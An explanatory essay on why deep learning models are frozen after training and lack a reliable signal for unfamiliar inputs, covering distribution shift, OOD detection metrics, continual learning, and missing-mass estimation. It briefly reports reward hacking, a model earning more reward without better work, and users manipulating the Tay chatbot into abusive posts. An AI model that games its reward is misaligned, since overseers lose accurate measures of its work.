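# Why deep learning systems are trained on stored data and released without a reliable signal for unfamiliar inputs

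## What does it mean to train a system first and use it afterwards?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most current image recognition, speech recognition and text generation. It uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input (such as the pixels of a photograph) into an output (such as a label, a steering angle or the next word of a text). What a network computes depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers collect examples of inputs paired with the desired outputs, then run a procedure called training, which automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs closely match the desired ones. In most cases, they then freeze the weights and put the network to use, so it keeps computing the same function whatever input it receives. This sequence is called the train-then-deploy pipeline.

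The difficult inputs are those that resemble nothing in the training examples. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models [Dr. Jeff Beck]* (2025), a podcast episode, the computational neuroscientist Jeff Beck described a thought experiment that he credited to a colleague. An AI system trained on forklifts, boxes and workers runs a warehouse, and one day a cat walks in. Beck used the story to argue for systems made of many small models that keep learning. For a simpler version, suppose that a robot's camera feeds a network with exactly three labels: box, pallet and person.

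### From examples to a released model

To build that network, engineers collect images from warehouse cameras and pay people to label each one. They set a portion of the images aside and train on the rest. Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, the loss, written $l(f(x), y)$ for a network $f$, an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a great many times. What goes down is the average loss over the $n$ training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

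$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A low value here proves little, because the network may simply have memorised the examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of an online deep learning textbook, compares this to a student who learns last year's exam answers by heart and freezes at a new question. Deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly assigned labels, so engineers measure the error a second time, on the images they set aside. By then the network is fixed, and those images had no influence on it, so their average loss is an ordinary estimate of a mean, much like an opinion poll. (Practice is messier. Developers also use held-out data to choose between versions of a model, which wears away its independence. The usual remedy is a third portion reserved for choosing, and the chapter admits that the boundary between the two held-out portions is often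 murky.)

If the error is low enough, the developers release the model. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the same textbook, treats this as the default approach. In its example, a company trains a cat detector on pictures of cats and dogs, ships it inside a cat door that lets only cats in, and never updates it except in extreme circumstances. Safety-critical industries add further checks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sets out a lifecycle for vehicles and robots in which independent testers check the model before release and a monitor runs beside it afterwards.

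The monitor is an addition to the basic training procedure, though. In the basic procedure, every training image has one of the three labels, and the loss falls when the network assigns the right one. No image is labeled "none of these", and no term in the loss depends on whether the network can tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### What a test score measures

A good score on held-out images justifies release only under an assumption: that the training images, the test images and the images in later use all come independently from one and the same probability distribution. Textbooks call this the IID assumption (independent and identically distributed), and Hodge and colleagues note that developers of autonomous systems often make it under the name of the closed-world assumption. Call the distribution $P$, with density $p(x,y)$. The quantity that the developers care about is the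 expected loss over it:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,l(f(x),y)\,] = \iint l(f(x),y)\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Nobody can calculate this exactly, since nobody knows $p$. The test score is an estimate of it from a finite sample.

The formula weights each kind of input by how often $P$ produces it. Suppose 60% of the warehouse images show boxes, 30% pallets and 10% people, and the network gets 1%, 2% and 5% of them wrong. Its overall error is 0.6% + 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.7%. $P$ never produces cats, so the network's output on a cat doesn't affect this figure. One network might label every cat "person", which would make the robot stop, while another might label every cat "box", which would make the robot try to pick it up. If the two networks agree on everything else, they have the same expected error and the same test score, and more testing on images from $P$ won't distinguish them.

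It hardly helps if cats occasionally appear among the images. If one image in 100,000 shows a cat, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none, and mislabeling every cat raises a network's error rate by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

Engineers who know what will change can sometimes correct for it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes weighting each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the training data. If night-time images make up 1% of the robot's training set but half of the images it will encounter in use, each one counts fifty times. This method can't correct for the cat, because its probability in the training data is zero, so the weight would be infinite and there is no cat image to apply it to.

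A held-out set also has the same flaws as the data it was taken from. The textbook's writers once advised a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. A held-out portion of the same samples would have confirmed the near-perfect score, even though that score would have meant very little for real patients.

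*Generalization* concludes that if the distribution may change between training and use, then without some further assumption "we cannot say anything about generalization". Good performance is then not guaranteed, though networks often do cope with changed conditions, and the textbook grants that developers sometimes "get lucky". But developers cannot tell in advance from the test score whether a network will cope.

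### How the world can come to differ from the data

A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use. The distribution $P$ is the product of two factors: $p(x)$, how often each input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$, which answer is right for that input.

In a covariate shift the inputs change and the right answers do not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The pixels are very different, but a box in the dark is still a box. In a semantic shift, new kinds of things appear for which the model has no correct label. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines this strictly: the set of labels in the test data and the set in the training data have no member in common. The cat belongs here. In a concept shift the relation between input and answer changes, even if the inputs look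 just as before. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies from one part of the United States to another, so that a translation system could be right in one region and wrong in the next. (Usage is not uniform: Hodge and colleagues file concept shift under semantic shift.)

These kinds of shift call for different behaviour. Under covariate shift, the network should ideally give the right answer without flagging the input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for novelty detection, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the classifier should still output "dog". Under semantic shift, the network has no right answer to give, so the best it can do is abstain, either by declining to answer or by handing the case to a person. Under concept shift, a signal for unfamiliar inputs would not help, however good it was. *Environment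 and Distribution Shift* gives the example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs becoming "cats". The pictures would be the same as the day before, so only fresh labels could reveal the change.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a process other than the one that produced the training data. Taken literally, this definition covers both the night-time box and the cat. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that detection research mainly targets semantic shift, which the cat illustrates, though some work argues for rejecting covariate-shifted inputs too, because accuracy usually drops on them.

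### Getting it right, being unsure, and noticing that something is new

A network can give the right answer for an unfamiliar input. Suppose a supplier switches to bright green boxes. The training set has no green boxes, but the network still outputs "box". An alarm about the unfamiliar input would only have wasted time.

Now suppose the camera photographs a loaded pallet from an angle at which it could be mistaken for a box. The training set contains hundreds of such views, and the people who labelled them disagreed. The network gives each label about half the probability. That uncertainty is appropriate, even though nothing about the image is new.

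Then comes the cat, and the network may well put 97% on "box". Here the input is new and the output shows no doubt at all. The probability that a network assigns to its own chosen answer, its confidence, ranks the three labels against one another, which is a different matter from asking whether any of them applies. (Good calibration, where stated confidence matches the share of right answers, is an average over a set of inputs and does not settle the question for a single strange one.)

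A system can also make errors on inputs that resemble its training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe. It can fail on a Chinese sign, which lies outside the conditions the designers planned for, on a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, or on a sign that the data covered but that training happened not to fit. They call all three cases out-of-distribution (OOD) in a broad sense, which suits a safety engineer who wants to catch them all. But an OOD detector that compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to flag the last sign, because the data already covered it.

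Definitions of OOD differ on this point. Zhang and colleagues define it by probability, as inputs that fall where the familiar distribution puts almost no mass. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* offers an alternative based on outcome, in which OOD inputs are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The green box could count as OOD under the first definition but not the second. Anyone who claims that a detector "works" should therefore specify whether it finds new inputs or inputs the model will get wrong.

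### A score and a threshold

In its usual form an OOD detector has two parts, a function $S(x)$ that gives every input a novelty score and a threshold $\lambda$:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{alarm} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{accept} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

Some papers, *ImageNet-OOD* among them, score familiarity instead and turn the inequality round. The difficulty lies in finding a good $S$. The threshold is a choice about which mistakes to tolerate. Take ten images from the warehouse with invented scores, in order:

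| Image | Kind | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Box | familiar | 5 |
| Pallet | familiar | 10 |
| Dented box | familiar | 15 |
| Person walking | familiar | 18 |
| Sleeping dog | OOD | 20 |
| Cat | OOD | 50 |
| Person in a rain poncho | familiar | 60 |
| Balloon | OOD | 70 |
| Open umbrella | OOD | 80 |
| Smoke | OOD | 90 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Five familiar and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The dog and the cat each outscore every familiar image except the poncho. The balloon, the umbrella and the smoke each outscore all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Ties count half under the definition in *In or Out?* (2023), but there are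 none here.

AUROC involves no threshold, but a robot needs one. FPR@95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts as familiar. With only five familiar images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to sit just above the poncho's score of 60. The dog and the cat also fall below that threshold, so the detector accepts two of the five OOD inputs and its FPR@95 is 40%, even though its AUROC seemed excellent. A threshold of 40 would have caught the cat but raised a false alarm for the poncho. Even at the standard setting, a robot that processes 10,000 familiar images in a shift raises about 500 false alarms.

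Papers from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) to *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count this way, but Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD inputs as the positives. Their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. For the ten images, this puts the threshold at the dog's score of 20 and wrongly flags one of the five familiar images, so the FPR@95 is 20%, compared with 40% under the other convention. The AUROC is 0.92 under both.

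Both measures also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picked. Without the dog and the cat in the table, the same detector with the same scores would have an AUROC of 1. Zhang and colleagues divide OOD images into two groups for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as airplanes and birds. "Near" images show other objects, like bottles and apples, while "far" images show digits, textures or scenery. Detectors do better on the far group, often by a wide margin.

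## Why do developers freeze a model at release instead of letting it keep learning?

Mathematically, developers could keep training a model after release. The program that adjusts its weights would run just as well a month later. A warehouse robot that mislabeled the first cat it saw, for example, could take a correction and do better with the next one. Updating a model on the stream of data it encounters in use is called continual learning. Most developers don't do it, and some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

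### New training can overwrite old answers

A model with two weights is enough to show the main technical problem. It computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 1. For the input (1, 1) the correct answer is 2, and the model gets it right. Then a new example turns up in use: input (1, 0), correct answer 0. The model outputs 1, so the training program sets about lowering the squared error. Each step changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's own input:

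$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - 2\eta\,(f(x) - y)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, say 0.25. Because $x_2$ is 0 in the new example, $w_2$ never changes, while $w_1$ halves at every step. If the program trains on both examples together, adding up the changes computed from each, the weights change differently.

| Step | Training on the new example only | Training on both examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
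| 1 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| 2 | (0.25, 1) | (0.5, 1.25) |
| 3 | (0.125, 1) | (0.375, 1.375) |
| In the limit | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

The weights (0, 1) give the right answer to the new example but the wrong answer, 1 instead of 2, to the old one. The weights (0, 2) fit both, so the model lost the old answer only because the loss no longer included the old example. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. Ordinary training avoids it by shuffling the examples so that every batch draws on the whole collection. A model that learned in use would instead get its examples in the order they occurred, one customer or one night shift after another.

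The obvious remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples in with the new. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught language models several batches of facts in sequence. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first batch. Replaying a sample of the earlier material alongside each new batch raised that figure to 84.8%. Even with rehearsal, though, a model taught in sequence recalled 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on them all at once. Rehearsal also requires the old data, which a company adapting someone else's released model usually doesn't have.

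Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by labeled answers), considers forgetting "totally curable". He and his former student Khurram Javed made the claim on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They have a stake in the claim because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually. As part of the solution, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size and learning those step sizes too. Most weights would then barely change when a new example arrives, which would preserve the knowledge they store.

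In the two-weight model this doesn't work. A tiny step size for $w_1$ protects the old answer but prevents the model from learning the new one, and no step size helps $w_2$, because the new example's gradient for that weight is always zero. A network with billions of weights has far more ways to store a new answer without changing an old one, so the two-weight case doesn't refute Sutton, but it shows that step sizes alone can't guarantee a solution. Javed added that developers couldn't simply apply the new algorithms to an existing model. They would have to train one from scratch, so that it learns how to learn along with everything else.

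A network that keeps learning for a long time can also get worse at learning new things, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks got gradually worse at learning each new task, until a deep network learned no better than a shallow one. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random weights. On the podcast, Sutton explained the loss by saying that ordinary training adds randomness only at the start and eventually uses it up.

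Later work suggests that the problem is still open. In one run by Liu and colleagues, a language model with eight billion weights learned six batches in sequence with rehearsal. At the end, it still scored at least 94% of its original score on every earlier batch. But its score on newly learned batches fell from 0.761 to 0.376 over the run. Some of that decline may be due to their method, which confines every weight to a narrow interval. The model also lost some general ability, dropping 13.7 points over the whole cycle on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages.

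Forgetting is a good reason not to update a large network's weights after every interaction. It is a weaker reason never to update them, since developers can periodically retrain on a mix of new and old examples, as many do.

### The right answer seldom arrives

In use, the robot receives an image without the correct answer. It outputs "box" and drives on, and nobody tells it whether that was right. The people who labeled the training images have moved on to other work.

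A developer could let the network train on its own outputs, but if it labels a cat "box", training on that label makes it more likely to mislabel the next cat the same way. Developers often do get correct labels, but too late or only for a biased selection of cases. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

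Language models are a partial exception. They learn by predicting the next word of a text, so they can train on what users type without anyone labeling it. This would teach a model to write more like its users, but wouldn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

Weaker feedback is more common than full answers. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point out that many deployments of AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks step by step) already produce some, such as when a customer accepts a solution or doesn't, or an employee edits a draft before sending it. They tested how much an agent can gain from such feedback on 97 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, each repeated four times. The model's weights stayed frozen, but after each conversation the agent wrote a short rule into a searchable external memory. When the agent learned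 only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without this memory. When it also received the verified solution after each failure, the rate reached 2.6 times that of the agent without memory.

These gains should be discounted somewhat because the company behind the experiment sells the memory system, the feedback was free of errors, and an agent that failed a task could be given the solution and then the same task again. The experiment does suggest that a single bit of feedback is useful if it is reliable, but a robot that gets no feedback can't use this method.

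### Tests and approvals refer to one set of weights

Updating a network changes the function it computes, so its old test score no longer strictly applies. Liu and colleagues argue that this, more than computing time, is the main drawback of continual learning after release. A released model has a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes outside approval. These all apply to one exact file, so in principle they must all be redone if the file changes.

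One proposed method offers a partial way to update a model after release while keeping the original recoverable. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, which can be stored in four bits. If three neighbouring values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every number between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. The method stores new knowledge by adjusting weights only within such ranges. A weight stored as 0.3 might become 0.27 in the updated model, and rounding it again gives back 0.3. If rounding returns the released value for every weight, the operator can recover the original file bit for bit and undo the update by subtracting it.

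This preserves the approved model as a reference point. Liu and colleagues say that the updated model behaves differently and that they don't claim its predecessor's validation carries over. An inspector would know exactly which approved model the update is based on and how far each weight may have moved from it, but would still have to test the updated version.

An external memory leaves the same gap but makes it harder to see. The weights of the agent in the banking experiment did not change, yet the agent behaved differently at the end because it was reading different notes. An approval that covered only the weights would have remained formally valid while the behaviour changed.

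Regulators have begun to deal with this by approving changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software that uses AI, lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes together with the device. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes covered by the plan don't need a new marketing application. Other modifications can still trigger one.

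If the maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans expects hospitals to buy new scanners, its plan might provide for retraining on images from those scanners and specify the accuracy that each new version must reach on a fixed test. The approval then covers the procedure for changing the weights as well as the weights themselves. This makes updating considerably easier and weakens the argument that approval requires a permanent freeze. But a manufacturer can only plan for changes it can describe beforehand, such as new scanners. It can't plan for a condition that no one thought to include in the training data, which is where learning in use would help most.

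### One file can serve everyone

Freezing a model also makes it cheaper to run, because all its users can share the same weights. A model with eight billion weights at four bits each takes up about four gigabytes. If a million users share it, the operator stores one copy per machine, and each machine can load a weight once and apply it to many users' requests at the same time. If every user had a personal copy that learned separately, the copies would take up about four million gigabytes, and a machine would have to load different weights for each user's requests.

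Engineers can store less for each user by keeping only a small correction instead of a full copy of the model. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns holds nearly 17 million numbers. A common type of correction builds its changes to that table from two narrow tables. If these have 64 columns each, they hold about 524,000 numbers in total, or about 3% as many. The operator still has to store, load and test a separate correction for every user.

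Javed would like to have a personal version anyway. On the Sequoia Capital podcast he complained that when a company pools everyone's feedback, he has to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the model learns. For a company that looks after a fleet of machines, uniformity has its own appeal. If one robot makes a mistake, engineers can reproduce it on any other robot, and one repair fixes them all. (The drawback is that all the robots also make the same mistake about cats.)

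### Users can teach the wrong things

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter and was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay has become the standard warning against learning from the public, but the evidence is less clear than its reputation suggests. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat what they wrote, which a system can do without learning anything. Microsoft didn't publish enough detail to show which posts were repeated and which were learned. The risk is still real, because anyone who can influence the training data can influence the weights, and a system that updates quickly leaves little time to notice a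 problem.

Developers can filter what a released model learns. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, the agent could store a lesson only after a conversation ended, and an automatic check was meant to reject malicious content. Such precautions reduce the risk, but they also slow learning and require someone to decide in advance what counts as a bad lesson.

Learning from users can also go wrong without any malice, if the developer rewards the wrong thing. GitHub once tuned Copilot, its assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, to maximise the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which people accept easily but gain little from. GitHub therefore added other measures, such as how much of the suggested code stays in the finished program.

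### The case against freezing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that many developers freeze systems that should keep learning. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to prefer actions that earn more. They call the usual practice of freezing a system after training "train-then-fix". Developers used it to build AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. They argue that these successes came where the environment stayed the same, engineers could simulate it well, or the system ran too briefly for the world to drift away from the training data.

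Longer deployments, however, face four sources of change after release, according to the paper. The system's own actions change its surroundings, for example when a recommendation service alters its users' tastes. The surroundings also change by themselves, with the seasons or as hardware wears out. The system's goals change when the law or its owner's priorities change. It also encounters situations that were missing from its training, because no finite training phase can include them all.

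Behdin and colleagues then borrow a definition under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best possible system for it never stops learning. Checkers doesn't meet this definition, because a program that has solved it has nothing left to learn. But if the world is too complicated for any fixed behaviour within the system's reach to be the best one, and rewards keep coming in after release, a system that ignores those rewards performs worse than it could. They call this situation measurable deployment.

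On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton and Javed give a general reason for models to keep learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any system in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Every model is therefore a rough approximation, and the best a system can do is keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. One of the hosts objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied by asking how many engineers it had taken to build and repair the simulators. He was conceding that the method works when a company can afford it, but objecting that people have to find each discrepancy between the simulator and the real world and fix it by hand.

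The argument about change seems right, and few developers would deny it. The disagreement is more about the practical burdens of updating a model. Behdin and colleagues define the best system as the one that scores highest on some measure of performance. That measure leaves out repeat approvals, sabotage by users and the storage of a million copies unless someone includes them, so a system might perform better by learning forever and still not be worth the trouble.

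They address several objections. One is that retraining already lets companies adapt their models. They agree that retraining is a form of continual learning, but they dislike that people choose when to do it, when the system could choose for itself. Another is that fixed systems are safer because engineers can test them thoroughly. They reply that a fixed system either deteriorates or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. That is true, but it doesn't show that a system that changes itself carries fewer risks. They also advise practitioners to keep a fallback that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly, and the natural candidate is a frozen model that somebody has tested.

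Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems with a reward signal that the developer can trust, which is the concession that matters most for the warehouse robot. They compare a robot vacuum cleaner in the factory, where instruments can score everything it does, with the same machine in a home, where feedback is sporadic at best. They make this concession because without any reward, they write, "there is nothing to learn from".

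### Two systems that learn in use

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change. If the programmer presses the Tab key, the editor makes the change. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains the model on these decisions. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

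$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so training pushes the model to suggest nothing below that. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion, which helps prevent the flood of trivial suggestions that GitHub worried about.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so after every update the company must release the new version to users and collect their reactions. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which some 25 to 33 million requests come in, assuming an even rate. Javed considers this volume essential. He said on the podcast that an update from a single example would damage what the model already knows, whereas a large batch from many users smooths out the damage. A system with a single stream of experience, like one robot in one warehouse, can't draw on many users in this way.

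Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore. Behdin and colleagues cite this improvement as a benefit of systems that never stop learning, which goes further than the company's account does. Jain compares the new model only with the old one, not with a model that received the same feedback all at once, so the gain could come from the feedback itself, however often the company used it.

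Each version of Tab also has fixed weights while people use it, so the company still trains each version before deploying it, but has shortened the process to about two hours. Its coding agent, Composer, works similarly. In a March 2026 post, Cursor describes a cycle of about five hours, after which it releases the new version only if the results are good. The measured gains were modest, with the agent's edits staying in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies falling by 3.13%. The post also discusses reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing better work.

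The ride-hailing company Lyft went further and let its system learn continuously. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it matches drivers with passengers. The system keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of what a driver in situation $s$ (a place and a time, roughly) will go on to earn. After each match it corrects that estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\bigr)$$

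The fare is $r$, the driver's situation after a trip of duration $d$ is $s'$, $\gamma$ discounts later earnings, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose the estimate was \$30, the trip pays \$20, and a driver at the destination can expect to earn another \$25. Ignoring the discount, the total is \$45, so the old estimate was \$15 too low, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it rises to \$31.50.

Testing the system was laborious. Lyft couldn't test it on only half the users in a city, because a better distribution of drivers would have helped the other half too. Instead, the company switched it on and off everywhere for a month and compared the periods with and without it. With the system on, there were 13% fewer requests for which no driver was available and 3% fewer cancellations by passengers. Lyft rolled it out in 2021 and estimates internally that it brings in more than \$30 million a year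 in additional revenue.

The Lyft case is weak evidence for continual *deep* learning, because Lyft's learner isn't a deep network. It adds up values for map squares, times of day and vehicle types, each with a preset weighting. A correction for downtown at midnight therefore has little effect on the airport on Monday morning, so the system largely avoids the forgetting common in deep networks. Azagirre and colleagues rejected deep learning as not transparent enough for such a critical component. Even with the simpler design, they write, it is "difficult to trust an algorithm that can change itself in real time".

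Both companies get prompt feedback on each action, which most developers lack. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, and a trip ends in a fare, usually within the hour. Mistakes also do little harm, since a bad suggestion distracts a programmer for a moment and a poor match adds a few minutes of waiting. A program that reads brain scans doesn't get such prompt feedback, and its mistakes can do serious harm.

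### Would learning in use show which inputs are new?

A system that learns from feedback responds to error, and error is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. A Lyft driver may get an unusually high fare on an ordinary evening, and the estimate jumps even though the situation is familiar. The bright green box is new to the warehouse network, but the network labels it correctly, so the error is small and the weights hardly change. In Miami, the values that Lyft's system assigned to drivers rose on New Year's Eve, when demand went up and drivers were scarce, and returned to normal several days later. The system handled the exceptional week without identifying it as exceptional.

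Cursor Tab comes closer to a warning signal, because its model has learned when to show no suggestion. But Jain explains that a suggestion often has a low chance of acceptance because even perfect knowledge wouldn't reveal what the programmer wants to do next. So when the model shows nothing, the programmer can't tell whether the code is unfamiliar to it or familiar but ambiguous. The model also can't have learned from rejections to hold back on a kind of code it has never encountered, because those rejections come only after it has made some bad suggestions.

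Training also doesn't reliably show whether material is new. Liu and colleagues taught a model eight Python libraries (collections of ready-made code) one at a time. Its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the libraries it knew least about, but by only 2.7 points on one it already knew comparatively well. The training loss still fell normally on that library, so anyone watching it would have concluded that the model was learning something new. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single library.

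Jeff Beck, whose warehouse story supplied the cat, wants a system that notices first and learns afterwards. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026) he called continual learning one of the most critical missing elements of today's AI. Something surprising should cause the system to switch learning on, and a model made up of separate objects could then add a brand new object to explain what it has seen. Among the existing approaches he mentioned Dirichlet process priors, a statistical method that leaves the number of kinds of things open. If the system has seen $n_k$ objects of each known kind $k$, the probability that the next object $x$ belongs to a new kind is

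$$P(\text{new} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{new}}(x) + \sum_k n_k\,p_k(x)}$$

where $p_k(x)$ is how probable such an image is for kind $k$, $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ is how probable it is for some kind not yet seen, and $\alpha$ (no relation to Lyft's learning speed) expresses how readily the system expects new kinds.

Suppose the robot has seen 999 objects and $\alpha$ is 1. If the cat's image has a probability of 0.01 under "something new" and only 0.000001 under each known kind, the odds are about ten to one in favour of a new kind, and the robot adds one. But if its model of boxes is so broad that it also gives the image a probability of 0.01, and 500 of the 999 objects were boxes, the odds are at least 500 to one against a new kind, and the robot classifies the cat as a box. Beck's design therefore needs a working novelty signal before any learning can begin,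 and the quality of that signal depends on the probabilities the model assigns to images unlike any it has seen.

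## Why does more data from familiar situations add so little?

Larger data sets generally lower a model's error, but additional examples of common situations improve it less and less. Random collection produces mostly these examples and reaches rare situations slowly. A warehouse camera, for instance, mostly records boxes, and the ten-millionth picture of a box does little to prepare a network for a cat. This makes it hard for developers to collect so much data before release that the model rarely receives an unfamiliar input and they no longer need a reliable signal for one.

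### How long a rare situation stays unseen

Suppose that a situation has probability $p$ of appearing in any one sample, and that the samples are independent. One sample misses it with probability $1-p$, so $D$ samples all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^D \approx e^{-pD}$$

Pallets made up 30% of the warehouse images, so the chance that 20 images contain none is less than one in a thousand. For a situation with a probability of one in a million, the chance of never recording it is 37% after one million samples and 5% after three million. As a rule of thumb, a developer needs about $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of recording a situation with probability $p$ at least once.

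One situation that rare hardly affects a model's overall performance, but a great many of them together can. Suppose that common scenes make up 90% of what the robot encounters, and that the other 10% consists of 100,000 different oddities, each with a probability of one in a million. Statisticians call the share of future inputs whose kind is absent from the data the missing mass. Its expected value adds up the contributions of all kinds $k$:

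$$\mathbb{E}[M_0] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^D$$

After one million images, 37% of the oddities are still missing, so about 3.7% of the robot's inputs will be of a kind it has never seen. After three million, that share falls to 0.5%, but only about 32,000 of the two million additional images, or 1.6%, show an oddity for the first time. The rest repeat something the developer already had.

Real cameras do worse than this because their images are not independent. Ten pictures of the same aisle taken within one second are hardly more likely to include a cat than one picture.

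### Estimating what the data leaves out

Nobody knows the probabilities in that formula, but there is a way to estimate the missing mass without them. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Count the kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, call that number $\Phi_1$, and divide by the sample size:

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

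Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, introduce the problem by asking how likely the next ball from an urn is to have a colour that nobody has drawn yet. The formula $\Phi_1/n$ estimates this probability, where $\Phi_1$ is the number of colours drawn exactly once and $n$ is the number of balls drawn. To see why it works, we can set aside one ball from the sample and check whether its colour appears among the others. If that colour was drawn only once, it would be new to anyone who had seen only the other balls. When we repeat this for every ball, the share with a new colour is exactly $\Phi_1/n$.

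If people sorted 10,000 warehouse images into kinds and found 120 kinds with a single image each, the estimated chance that the next image shows a new kind would be 1.2%. The removed-ball argument strictly applies to a sample of 9,999, but Lee and Böhme's bound on the resulting bias is only 0.02 percentage points here. Random sampling can cause a larger error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which for 10,000 images means a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points in the worst case.

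An error of that size is harmless when the missing mass is 20% but serious when it is 0.1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can keep its error small relative to the missing mass for every possible distribution, however large the sample. A developer who finds no singletons gets an estimate of zero, but some mass may still be missing.

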